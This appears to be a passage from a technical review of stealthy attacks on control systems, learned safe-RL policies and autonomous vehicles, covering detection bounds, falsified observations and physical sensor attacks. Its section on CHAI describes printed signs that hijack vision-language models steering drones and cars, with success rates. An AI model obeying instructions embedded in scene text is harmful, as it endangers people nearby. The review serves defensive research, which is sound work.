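Bai and colleagues call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector is more likely to raise an alarm under attack than without one. This is the case exactly when the divergence is zero. They also define a weaker form with a level *ε*. For any detector that catches the attack with at least some fixed probability, the probability of a false alarm can shrink no faster than *e* to the power −*εk* as the number of samples *k* grows. An attack can meet this condition only if the divergence grows in the long run by no more than *ε* per sample. Neither definition refers to a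 particular statistic or threshold, so both also cover detectors that nobody has invented yet.

They then derive the greatest damage possible at each level, measured as the long-run average squared error in the predicted readings, scaled by the normal variance of the residuals. With *n* readings, an attack at level *ε* can raise this error by at most

*n*(*δ* − 1), where *δ* solves *δ* = 1 + 2*ε*/*n* + log *δ*.

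At *ε* = 0 the solution is *δ* = 1, so a strictly stealthy attacker causes no additional error. The damage rises steeply once the attacker accepts even slight detectability. For one reading, *ε* = 0.01 allows an increase in error of up to 0.21 times the normal residual variance, and quadrupling *ε* roughly doubles this. Bai and colleagues also show that the bound is tight for plants whose inputs can produce any desired pattern of outputs, and that the attacker needs only a model of the plant and the normal control commands to reach it.

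The zero-damage result assumes a linear plant with Gaussian noise and no zero dynamics, and an attacker who replaces the commands to the actuators but leaves the sensors alone. Because the sensor readings are still accurate, any harm has to show up in them. An attacker who also falsifies the readings can hide the harm, as in the covert attacks that Teixeira and colleagues describe.

The analysis also splits the evidence into two parts: how far each residual's distribution departs from normal, and how well earlier residuals predict the next one. The residuals of a correctly tuned Kalman filter are independent of each other, so dependence between them counts as evidence. A detector that checks only the size of each residual misses this dependence.

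For a constant shift in Gaussian residuals, the divergence has a simple form. Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, give it as half the squared shift, scaled by the covariance, which in the drift example is *d*²/(2*S*) per sample. By the time the margin is gone, the total is

*m*/(*Kd*) × *d*²/(2*S*) = *md*/(2*KS*).

The total is proportional to the shift *d*, so an attacker with enough time can make it as small as they like. It is 4.5 at the break-even shift of 0.04 m and about 0.11 at 0.001 m, but the attack takes 15 minutes at the smaller shift.

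Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, turn such a total into a limit on every detector:

chance of detection − chance of a false alarm ≤ √(1 − *e*^(−*D*)).

For a total of 0.11, the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate can't exceed 33 percentage points. This bound is somewhat loose, since the best possible detector for this shift reaches a difference of about 19 points. A test that wrongly flags 5% of normal drives would therefore catch at most 24% of the attacks. Only more information, such as the second position sensor, could improve on that.

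Khazraei and colleagues define stealth by the total divergence, while Bai and colleagues define it by the divergence per sample. If only the rate is limited, evidence accumulates and a patient defender eventually detects the attack, whereas an attack that keeps the total within a limit stays hidden indefinitely. The limit on the total is stricter for the attacker, but a plant where an attack can meet it is in a worse position. For a car that can leave its lane in half a minute, the total up to that moment matters more than what a detector could establish after an hour.

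Dong and Teixeira use the divergence to improve the defence. They consider an attacker who adds a constant bias to some sensors while others are secured. They find the smallest divergence among biases that would do a given amount of harm, and choose the estimator's gain to make it as large as possible. The ordinary Kalman filter is the best choice at the moment the attack begins, whichever sensors the attacker controls. For later moments, they search for other gains using approximations, because the exact problem is too hard to solve directly. They demonstrated the method on a thermal system. It makes the least visible attack easier to detect, but it can't reveal an attack when the readings are fully consistent with a false state.

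### Controllers that act on camera images

These theorems mostly assume that sensor readings depend linearly on the state. A camera image, however, contains millions of values that depend on the car's position in a complicated way. Khazraei and colleagues extended the analysis to controllers that use such images, both modular ones and ones that map pixels directly to actions.

Khazraei and colleagues model the image as a function *G*(*x*) of the plant's state. The plant can be nonlinear, with Gaussian disturbances. In this model, the vision network's error stays below a bound *γ* near the operating point, and without an attack the closed loop returns quickly to its target. The attacker knows the plant's dynamics and can replace the images and the other sensors' readings at every step. Khazraei and colleagues write that physical spoofing may not be enough for this, so the attacker would have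 to alter the data inside the vehicle, for instance through the camera's firmware. A plant is attackable at levels (*ε*, *α*) if some attack moves the state at least *α* from its target while no detector beats a random guess by more than *ε*.

In their proofs, the attacker sends the controller images and readings from a fictitious plant that is behaving normally. For example, a lane-keeping controller would receive the view from a car in the middle of its lane, with matching readings from the other sensors, while the real car moves towards the edge. This applies the idea behind the falsified pair of lane distances to images.

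This attack also differs from the adversarial examples of Szegedy and colleagues. The false images need not be close to the true ones, and the difference grows as the real car moves away from the position they show. The vision network correctly reads a picture of the wrong place. Hardening it against small changes in its input would therefore give no protection. By contrast, an attack that only tries to disrupt the network is often easy to detect. Khazraei and colleagues mention an earlier attack that misled a steering network with black lines painted on the road, which a later detector easily caught.

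How well the attacker can hide depends on what they know during the attack. If they can estimate the plant's true state accurately, *ε* can be arbitrarily close to zero. If they have only a model and the plant is nonlinear, they must choose between more harm and better concealment. If the plant is linear, a model works as well as an accurate state estimate.

Two properties that engineers usually want, a fast-settling closed loop and accurate vision, make it easier for the attacker to stay hidden. The fictitious plant starts slightly away from the normal course, and this mismatch is the only evidence a detector could use. The faster the closed loop settles, the sooner the mismatch disappears. *Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khazraei, 2023), a dissertation, shows that for a linear plant with an unstable mode, *ε* can be made arbitrarily small when the vision error *γ* is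 small, whereas a large *γ* may leave the attacker with no guarantee of stealth. Khazraei doesn't recommend poor vision as a defence, since it would make the car worse at everyday driving.

Khazraei tested the theory on two simulated systems. The first was an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps it upright. A vision network trained on 500 pictures estimated the rod's angle for the detector, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning used the image pixels and the measured angular velocity. The attacks drove the rod into the unsafe region. As the theory predicts, the residual looked the same as in normal operation when the attacker's estimate of the state was accurate, and became larger when the estimate was poor.

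The second was a car travelling at 25 m/s, with a dashboard camera, a noisy heading sensor and a learned steering controller. Khazraei set a chi-squared and a CUSUM detector to a false-alarm rate of 5% and ran 1,000 simulations. The car left the centre of its lane in whichever direction the attacker chose. Both detectors raised alarms at the same average rate before and after the attack began.

The simulations cover only two detectors, both based on residuals, so the claim about all detectors depends on the proofs. The proofs show that suitable false images exist, but not how an attacker could compute them. Producing a convincing view from another position in real time, with changing traffic and light, is hard, and every flaw in the images would give a detector more evidence. The assumption that the image depends only on the state also leaves out other road users. The results are best read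 as a warning about what consistency checks can guarantee, not as evidence that such an attack is practical on a real road.

The dissertation also says that the harm stays limited if the controller's structure is changed slightly and both the controller and the uncontrolled plant have a property called incremental input-to-state stability. Roughly, two copies of a plant with this property end up close together if they start in different states but receive similar inputs. A heated tank that loses warmth to its surroundings behaves like this, so a false reading can't hide an ever-growing error in its temperature. But two cars that start half a metre apart and receive the same steering commands stay half a metre apart, so their protection has to come from a position reading that the attacker can't falsify.

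## Do controllers trained to be safe stay safe when their observations are falsified?

An attacker who falsifies readings still has to get the controller to do something dangerous, and engineers can train a controller to avoid danger. Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At every step, the policy observes the state of the plant, picks an action and receives a numerical reward that measures progress on its task. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total reward.

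If speed earns enough reward, such a policy may accept an occasional crash. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds a second number, the cost, which counts violations of the safety constraint. In the form used by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, training looks for the policy *π* that

maximises *J*ᵣ(*π*) subject to *J*_c(*π*) ≤ *κ*.

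Here *J*ᵣ(*π*) is the expected sum of the rewards *γ*ᵏ*r*ₖ, and *J*_c(*π*) is the expected sum of the costs *γ*ᵏ*c*ₖ. The factor *γ*, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. The cost limit is *κ*.

A limit on average cost is weaker than a constraint that must hold at all times. *Vulnerability Exploration of Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems via STL Mining* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets a cost limit of 25 for one simulated task with 1,000-step episodes. If each unsafe step costs 1, that limit allows about 25 unsafe steps per episode on average.

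### What the cost limit leaves out

The average in *J*_c(*π*) also covers only episodes in which the policy receives the true state *x*ₖ. If an attacker feeds it a false state *ν*(*x*ₖ) instead, the policy picks the action that suits the false state, but the plant's next state depends on the true one. In effect, a different policy, *π* combined with *ν*, controls the plant, and training never measured or limited that policy's cost.

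In a made-up example, a car must stay below 1.5 m/s, earns more reward the faster it goes, and has learned to hold 1.48 m/s. If an attacker lowers every speed reading by 0.05 m/s, the car accelerates until the reading is 1.48 again, at a true speed of 1.53 m/s, which also earns it more reward. If each step above the limit counts as one violation, a 300-step drive has no violations with true readings and almost 300 with false ones.

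Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, proposed a model for this situation, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action. The state-adversarial version adds an adversary *ν* and, for each state *x*, a set *B*(*x*) of false states that the adversary may show. At each step:

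- the adversary picks a false state *x̃*ₖ from *B*(*x*ₖ),
- the policy picks an action *u*ₖ based on *x̃*ₖ,
- the plant moves to a new state that depends on *u*ₖ and the true state *x*ₖ.

The set *B*(*x*) usually contains every state in which each reading differs from its true value by at most a fixed amount, called the perturbation budget. Budgets are hard to compare across tasks because the readings have different units and ranges.

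Researchers also use the word "robust" for policies that can cope with uncertainty in the physical system being controlled. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing this with robustness to falsified observations. A policy trained to handle the worst plausible road surface may have no protection against a false speed reading.

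### More reward and more danger

Early attacks on learned policies tried to lower the reward. Liu and colleagues showed that raising it can be more dangerous. They call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy within the cost limit. Every tempting policy exceeds the limit, since otherwise it would be the best policy within it. So if false observations make the best policy within the limit earn more reward, the policy under attack becomes tempting and must exceed the limit. The proof assumes that the original policy is exactly optimal and that the attacker's budget is large enough to raise the reward.

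Liu and colleagues prove that, whenever tempting policies exist, the best permitted policy in a slightly enlarged class also has an expected cost equal to the limit *κ*. If its expected cost were lower, another permitted policy could use the remaining allowance to earn more reward.

The tests used trained policies for three simulated robots. In the run task, a robot earns reward for running fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. In the circle task, it earns reward for following a circle that is wider than the permitted zone. The attacker knew the policy and its learned estimates of future reward and cost. The figures below are per-episode averages for the attack that tries to raise the reward, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other two robots.

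| Robot and task | Normal reward | Reward under attack | Normal cost | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 561 | 625 | 0.2 | 184 |
| Drone, run | 346 | 359 | 0 | 79 |
| Ant, run | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 121 |
| Car, circle | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89 |
| Drone, circle | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20 |
| Ant, circle | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 81 |

In four of the six cases, an operator who tracked only performance would have seen a robot doing slightly better than usual. The other two policies lost much of their reward, so a performance monitor could have caught those attacks. An older attack, which tries to change the policy's actions as much as possible, was good at lowering the reward but poor at raising the cost. Liu and colleagues suggest that robots earning less reward may have stayed away from the dangerous regions.

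### What the attacker has to know

Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, varied the attacker's knowledge. All their attackers know the safety constraint and can alter every sensor reading, but only some know the policy or the plant's dynamics. The tests used two simulated navigation tasks and two classical control problems, a DC motor and a bicycle model. Without an attack, the policies broke the constraint in fewer than 2% of runs on the navigation tasks and fewer than 1% on the control problems. The table gives the share of 500 runs that broke the constraint at the largest attack budget, 0.15. The last column shows the most successful of three earlier attacks, which target the reward or the actions and were run without access to the policy.

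| Task | Attacker knows policy and dynamics | Attacker knows neither | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach a goal | 74.6% | 38.6% | 11.4% |
| Car, circle | 90.4% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| DC motor | 46.0% | 22.4% | 21.2% |
| Bicycle | 46.2% | 28.8% | 23.0% |

The very high rates depend on inside knowledge. Without it, the new attack far outperformed the earlier ones only on the first task. Jiang and colleagues also attacked policies from four other safe-learning algorithms on the two navigation tasks. At the largest budget, Liu and colleagues' attack on the cost, adapted to work without access to the policy, caused more violations than Jiang and colleagues' attack without inside knowledge in all eight combinations of algorithm and task.

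They also found that lowering the reward works well as an attack when the task is balancing a pole on a moving cart. The controller has to keep the pole upright and the cart near the centre, and the reward measures the same thing. With a budget of 0.03, a reward-lowering attack made every run fail, while the attack aimed at the safety constraint left 54% of runs successful. Whether performance monitoring helps therefore depends on how closely the task links performance and safety.

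Whether a monitor detects the attack also depends on where it gets its data. Jiang and colleagues required that progress towards the goal, when computed from the false readings, look at least as good as it would from the true ones. But under the strongest attack, the point robot reached its goal in only about 20% of runs, down from more than 95%. An independent check on whether it had arrived would have revealed the problem.

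Fan and colleagues do not assume that the attacker knows the safety limits. Their attacker knows only the type of task and the meaning of the main variables, and has recordings of the controller at work. From 100 recorded episodes, they inferred walls at ±1.009 m, when the real walls were at ±1 m. For a swimming robot, they inferred a speed limit of 0.2265 m/s, compared with the true limit of 0.2282 m/s. However, the recordings included the cost signal, which marks unsafe episodes and which an outsider would rarely have.

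When this attacker also knew the policy and the dynamics, it caused violations in more than 90% of episodes on two of three simulated tasks. On the third, the policy was safe in only 41% of episodes before the attack and 10% under it. Fan and colleagues write that the version without this knowledge also clearly outperformed the earlier attacks, but their figures for cost per unit of perturbation don't consistently support this. At the largest budget, an earlier gradient-based attack scored higher on two of the three tasks.

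### An attack from recordings of safe driving

The same group went further in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), where the attacker knows the controller only from 20 recorded episodes of normal, safe operation. The recordings have no safety labels, and the attacker never submits test inputs to the controller. However, the attacker needs a simulator of the same task beforehand and must be able to read and alter the observations during the attack.

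The tests covered car and drone versions of the run and circle tasks, and a simulated road. At the largest attack budgets shown, the average cost per episode rose from 0.1 to 257 for the running car and from 0 to 256 for the running drone. An episode lasts at most 300 steps and each step adds at most 1 to the cost, so both spent most of their time in violation. On the simulated road, where only speeding counted towards the cost, it rose less, from 0.01 to 12.

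The attack did more harm than random perturbations in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget. In the other three, all on the run tasks at smaller budgets, random perturbations did at least as much harm. In 7 of the 12, the attack also did more harm than the two attacks by Liu and colleagues that use the victim's own estimates of reward and cost. As the budget grew, the running drone's cost rose from 9 to 256 while its reward rose from 829 to 964, so a performance monitor could again be misleading.

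The attack caused about as much cost with recordings of another safe policy for the same task as with recordings of the target controller itself (a median ratio of 1.03). Keeping its driving logs secret therefore gives an operator little protection if someone else publishes logs for the same task.

Fan and colleagues also ran the attack on a small robot car with a camera, driving segments of up to 300 steps on an indoor track:

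- Under the attack, the car left the track in 17 of 19 segments, after a median of 93 steps.
- Under two earlier attacks given the same information, it left the track in 10 of 25.
- It never left the track under random perturbations of the same size (5 segments) or without an attack (20 segments).

Attacks that used knowledge of the policy raised the average cost to 82% of the maximum, compared with 65% for attacks that did not, but this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.24).

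This result is stronger evidence than a simulation because the test included real motors and camera noise. But the attacker altered data inside the car's software, namely the compressed camera image, the speed and the turning rate. Fan and colleagues describe the threat as a compromised perception system and did not try to fool the camera from outside. They tested one policy on one track, so the result shows that the attack can work on a physical robot but not how often it would work on others.

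Total cost can also fall when an attack does more damage. In simulation, larger attack budgets raised the circling drone's cost per step from 0.092 to 0.264, but the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%, so the drone had less time to accumulate cost and the total fell. Fan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting violations per step and early endings alongside the total.

### Does robust training help?

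Two kinds of training are meant to make policies more robust. In adversarial training, the policy learns while an attacker falsifies its observations. Regularisation penalises the policy when a small change in an observation causes a large change in its action. Zhang and colleagues found simple adversarial training ineffective for many tasks, but reported that regularisation greatly increased reward under attack.

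There is a theoretical reason to favour smooth policies for safety as well. Liu and colleagues prove that a single false observation can raise the expected cost by at most

2*Lδ* · *C* · (*p* + *γ*/(1 − *γ*)).

*L* measures how sharply the policy's choice of action responds to its input, *δ* is the budget, *C* is the highest possible cost of one step, and *p* is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step. If *γ* is 0.99, the fraction is 99, while *p* can't exceed 1, so the bound depends far more on the policy's smoothness (*L*) than on the immediate danger (*p*).

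The experimental results conflict, though. Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training with their own attacks protected policies well and that regularisation mostly failed. Fan and colleagues ran their attack, which is based on recordings, on defended policies that Liu and colleagues had released, and found nearly the opposite. The table compares the average cost for the circling car.

| Training | Liu and colleagues, budget 0.05 | Fan and colleagues, budget 0.10 |
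|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89 | 97 |
| Random noise | 95 | 72 |
| Adversarial, reward-raising attack | 1.7 | 67 |
| Adversarial, cost-raising attack | 9.0 | 65 |
| Regularised, original form | 94 | 56 |
| Regularised, cost-raising attack | 88 | 0.8 |
| Regularised, reward-raising attack | 84 | 31 |

The attack budget probably explains part of this. Liu and colleagues tested each policy at the budget used in its training, while Fan and colleagues doubled that budget for the car. The two studies also used different attacks, and Fan and colleagues tested only one trained policy per defence, while Liu and colleagues averaged over five. For the running drone, adversarial training raised the cost under attack to 108 or 210, compared with 66 for the undefended policy.

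Both defences also reduced normal performance. In Liu and colleagues' tests, adversarial training lowered the circling car's reward from 447 to about 270, and some regularised policies failed to learn their task. Fan and colleagues report a normal reward of 553 for a regularised running drone, compared with 1,137 without the defence. A controller that is hard to mislead because it barely responds to its observations may be of little use.

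A larger safety margin gave more predictable protection. Running cars trained with a different algorithm drove more slowly and earned rewards of 721 to 794 instead of 853. Fan and colleagues' attack caused them no cost at budgets up to 0.10. At 0.20, the cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the faster car.

Operators could also try to spoil the recordings an attacker learns from. Fan and colleagues added noise or random driving to the published episodes. This usually weakened the attack on the circling drone, but sometimes made the attack on the running drone stronger, by up to 25 times. Jiang and colleagues suggest hiding safety-related information in the policy's gradients, but that would do little against an attacker who never uses gradients. Formal checks and filters on the policy's actions are a separate defence.

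### Measuring stealth over a whole sequence

These studies limit how much each observation can be changed, and attacks that make only small changes are often assumed to be stealthy. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) argue that stealth should be judged by how easily someone could detect the attack from the whole sequence of observations and actions. Someone could notice small changes that make the plant appear to jump about, but miss large changes that are consistent with each other.

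The simplest example has two starting states, A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, and a controller that picks an action based on the state it sees. An attacker who always swaps the two misleads the controller every time, but A then appears in two thirds of runs instead of one third, so counting the observations reveals the attack. The attacker can avoid this by always showing B when the true state is A, but showing A only half the time when the true state is B. The controller then sees A in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of runs, the same as with no attack. No test on its observations can reveal this attack, although each false observation is as far from the true state as in the simple swap.

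Keeping the attack stealthy limits the harm here. The stealthy attack lowers the controller's expected reward, which depends on the state as well as the action, from 1 to 1/6, whereas the simple swap lowers it to 0.

For longer sequences, Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack *ε*-illusory if it does as much harm as possible while

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) ≤ *ε*,

where *P* and *Q* are the distributions of whole sequences without and with the attack. *D* is the same Kullback-Leibler divergence as in Bai and colleagues' analysis, but with the two distributions in the opposite order.

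They compared illusory attacks with conventional ones of the same maximum size on four simulated control tasks. The detector, which had learned the plant's normal behaviour and had a false-alarm rate of 3%, caught the conventional attacks almost every time but rarely caught the illusory ones. Without the detector, the conventional attacks did more harm. When detected attacks were counted as harmless, the conventional attacks did close to zero harm on average, and the illusory attacks did the most.

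Ten people then watched videos of two of the tasks. They easily picked out the conventional attacks, but judged illusory attacks unsuspicious almost as often as they did normal operation. With so few participants, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two. The attacker also had a model of the plant and set *ε* according to the detector's sensitivity, so a different detector might have done better. The experiments measured harm as lost reward, which does not always mean a safety violation, as the pole and the running robots show.

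The argument is still convincing as a definition of stealth, because the size of a change doesn't by itself determine whether anyone will notice it. Size does affect whether an attacker can produce the change, and robust training works better against small changes. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' tests, a defence that averages the policy's response over noisy copies of the observation improved performance under attack by 61% at a perturbation budget of 0.05, but by only 15% at 0.2.

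Liu, Jiang, Fan and their colleagues report no tests against a residual-based detector, which might have caught many of their attacks. Such a detector would have to work quickly, since half of the robot car's segments under attack lasted 93 steps or fewer.

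## What has been shown against vehicles?

The robot car in Fan and colleagues' test left its track because the attacker had altered data inside its software. On a public road, an attacker usually has to work from outside, and the resulting error may go no further than perception. Some studies follow the error further than others, so their results fall into three levels:

1. A perception component errs. For example, a network misses a pedestrian in an image.
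2. The planned motion changes. The software decides to brake, turn or drive on when it shouldn't.
3. The vehicle breaks a safety constraint in a closed loop. It hits something or leaves its lane while its own movements change what its sensors see.

An attack that succeeds at one level may not succeed at the next. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 papers and traced how each attack's error would travel through perception, tracking, prediction, planning and control. Many errors stop along the way. For example, a false obstacle triggers hard braking only if it appears close to the car or on course to come close.

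An attacker can make a lidar sensor receive false reflections that look like another car. Zhang, Luo and colleagues list several limits on this attack. The attacker can place only so many false points, all within a narrow angle, and newer lidars check the timing of pulses or encode them. Faking an object less than 5 m away remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors, so a phantom car directly ahead is an unlikely threat. They consider a medium-range phantom more feasible if it persists over many frames and seems to move, because the car may then predict a collision and brake.

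The test setting limits what a study can show. A recorded drive can't provide level 3 evidence, because the recording stays the same whatever the software outputs. A simulator can, but its sensors are simplified. Small robots have real cameras but lack a car's speed and full set of sensors.

### Stereo cameras that misjudge distance

A stereo camera takes two images side by side. Software finds the same point in both and measures how far it has shifted between them. Then

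distance = focal length × camera spacing / shift,

with the focal length and the shift in pixels. Take an invented camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a spacing of 12 cm. A point 10 m away shifts by 12 pixels. If the software is wrong by 4 pixels, it reports 15 m or 7.5 m, depending on the direction of the error. Repeated textures, such as the bars of a fence, invite this kind of mistake because several shifts match almost equally well.

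In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) exploited this weakness with simple repeating patterns and no adversarial machine learning. They tested two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo with lidar, and two commercial stereo cameras. On one of the cameras, an attacker could make an obstacle appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer than it was. These are level 1 results.

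The study also reached level 2. In a real driving setting, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the team projected a pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of that vehicle seem too close. The tests used a real vehicle at a controlled facility, and simulations showed the attack was feasible at speeds up to 40 km/h. Needless hard braking can cause a crash if another car is following closely, but neither account reports a collision.

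An obstacle that seems too far away could be more dangerous than one that seems too close. At 40 km/h, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 9 m to stop, so a 20 m error could leave no room to brake. But the error would have to last as the car approached, and in the invented example the same 4-pixel mistake makes an obstacle at 5 m appear only 1 m too far away. The reported braking result concerns an obstacle that seems too close.

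In the earlier *DepthVanish* (2025), simply repeating a pattern inside a patch had almost no effect: the system estimated 7.1 m for an object 7 m away. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness to how the cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, so the effect of repetition may depend heavily on the pattern and the camera. The fault also occurs without an attacker, so manufacturers have a reason to fix it regardless of attacks. Existing defences failed in the tests, and the team proposes a new one that uses the matching scores to detect and suppress doubtful depth estimates.

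*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a camouflage texture that covers an object and makes it blend into the background in the depth estimate. The texture worked in simulation and in real stereo images. In a full perception system for self-driving, it led to missed obstacles and faulty path planning, which is level 2.

### Signs that a model takes as instructions

Some experimental vehicles and drones use a vision-language model, which takes images and written instructions and answers in text. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a printed sign in the scene could take over such a model's decisions. Their attacker never touches the vehicle or its network, but knows the task and the model's standing instructions and can query the model beforehand. They searched automatically for signs that work from many viewpoints.

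A vision-language model converts the image and the operator's written instructions into the same internal form, and one language model processes both. The operator's orders and the words on a passing poster end up in the same input, with no reliable marker of who has authority. A conventional sign detector might mistake a poster for a traffic sign, but it doesn't follow instructions written on it. Ignoring all text in the scene isn't a good solution, because stop signs and the boards that road workers hold up are real instructions.

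The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Task | GPT-4o, images used in the search | GPT-4o, new images | InternVL, new images | InternVL, new images, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 81.8% | 81.9% | 51.3% | 33.1% |
| Drone landing | 72.8% | 71.4% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Drone tracking | 92.0% | 91.0% | 66.5% | 15.0% |

The paper's introduction reports a rate of up to 95.5% for tracking, higher than any figure in its results tables. Without an attack, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer in about 2% of the new driving images and none of the drone images. InternVL often gave the wrong answer even without an attack, so the sign raised its rate by only about 18 percentage points in driving. Burbano and colleagues think signs work better on new images with GPT-4o because it reads text better. If so, InternVL's lower rates aren't evidence of better judgement,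 and a model that gets better at reading could become easier to mislead.

The driving figures come from still photographs of streets, so a wrong answer changes the plan but no car moves. For drone landing, the team also ran a closed-loop simulation with two roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. The drone always landed on the clear roof without the sign, but flew to the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs with it. This is level 3 evidence in simulation, for a single scene and flight path.

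In another test, a second robot blocked the path of a small robot car. With a printed sign on or beside the obstacle, GPT-4o commanded the car to drive on in 88% to 93% of cases, compared with 4% without a sign. InternVL did so in 42% to 54% of cases, compared with 17% without a sign. These rates come from photographs that the robot's camera took in varying light and from varying positions, and the paper gives no count of actual collisions. They are best read as level 2 evidence with a real camera and a real sign.

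GPT-4o's written answer mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a crash, but cited the sign as a reason to think driving on was safe. Such stated reasons may not describe what determined the action.

Not every sign worked. In one street scene with pedestrians, the model correctly stopped despite a sign, but drove on when the same words appeared in different colours. So a developer who tries a few signs by hand and sees them fail has little evidence that the model resists such attacks. Both models date from 2024 and had no special training for driving, so the percentages don't transfer to newer or specialised systems.

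Possible defences include filtering text in images and requiring instructions to carry proof of their origin. Burbano and colleagues argue that both work only in restricted settings, because a car on a public street has to respond to people it has never met. They want the vehicle to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to the situation. An independent braking system that cannot read text would also help, because it would respond to an obstacle regardless of any text on it.

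### What counts as stealthy on a road

On a road, a stealthy attack must avoid triggering a detector, look unremarkable to people, produce plausible readings in each sensor, and keep those readings consistent with one another.

Few passers-by would pay attention to another poster in a street full of signs, but anyone who reads it may report it. *CHAI* added signs to street photographs digitally, and examples in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so the model may respond to a sign that many people nearby can't read. People are even less likely to notice a projection that lasts half a second.

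To seem plausible to a single sensor, a phantom car has to reflect about as much light as a real one and move smoothly from frame to frame. A real vehicle can't jump 12 m closer between two images, so software that checks for such jumps could catch a sudden error in depth.

An attacker who can fool only the camera has a harder time making the sensors agree. Written text is an exception because only the camera can read it, so the vehicle can't check its meaning against another sensor. Radar can still show that the way ahead is blocked, however.

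Zhang, Luo and colleagues did not systematically assess stealth in their review, and the success rates above don't measure it either. A driver or a police officer may still notice a sign that changes the model's decision in nine out of ten images. Monitoring the vehicle's internal network wouldn't help much to detect such a sign, since the camera's messages are genuine.

### How much do extra sensors and tracking help?

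Combining sensors, known as sensor fusion, should make an attack harder if each sensor can overrule the others, but in practice this depends on how much weight the system gives each one. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that combine camera and radar, two for detecting objects and three for estimating depth. Using recordings of real drives, they applied eight disturbances to the camera images and three to the radar data, disturbing only one sensor at a time.

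The camera disturbances, mostly blur, badly degraded performance on both tasks even at moderate strength. The radar disturbances had smaller effects, especially on object detection. The models rely heavily on the detailed camera image and use the sparse radar points as a supplement, filtered and weighted by confidence, so an intact radar couldn't make up for a degraded camera. Zhou and colleagues recommend that the system estimate how reliable each sensor is at any moment, check the sensors against each other, and give less weight to a failing one. This is level 1 evidence from recorded data, and it concerns general loss of accuracy rather than the deliberate hiding of an obstacle.

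An attacker can also try to fool two sensors at once. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted a false object into camera images and added matching lidar points at the same position. In a test on 400 recorded scenes, this deceived a modern perception model in 85.5% of cases, so agreement between sensors doesn't prove that an object exists. However, they edited the data directly and built no physical equipment. On a road, an attacker would have to keep two separate signals aligned in space and time while the car moved, which the test didn't cover.

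A tracker follows objects through successive frames, so it can filter out brief errors, such as an object that appears in only one frame. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, an attack needs to succeed in several frames to mislead a tracker, and must succeed even more reliably to mislead the module that predicts where objects will go. But a tracker also bridges gaps in detection, so once it starts following a false object, it can continue through frames in which the attack fails. The prediction module can then turn a small error in the object's position into a larger error in its predicted path.

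A tracker that waited longer before reacting would filter out more attacks, but it would also react later to real obstacles. The stereo attack needed only half a second, and waiting long enough to dismiss such an error would let a car at 40 km/h travel another 5.6 m before reacting to a real obstacle.

### Tests on commercial cars

In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported the first physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system in real driving conditions. Most later studies tested only one car model or none, so they did not show how widely such attacks work.

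Wang, Xie and colleagues reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a traffic sign from a car, and tested them on four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2024). They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using two public networks and hoped they would also work on the cars. Counting both stop signs and speed-limit signs, and the functions each car supported, they had 30 combinations.

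The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 cases. The other two attacks worked in all three runs, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car model. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks carried over to other networks. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one of the two that worked had a published rate of 18.9%. Results on research models therefore did not reliably predict success on these cars.

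Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four car models kept a sign in memory after detecting it for one second. The cars stored it for at least 60 seconds, the longest time tested, and dropped it only after passing the place where it had stood. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object within about 3 seconds.

This memory makes hiding a sign harder, since one brief detection is enough for the car to remember it. Suppose the approach to a sign consists of *m* short stretches, and the attack succeeds in stretch *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. Then

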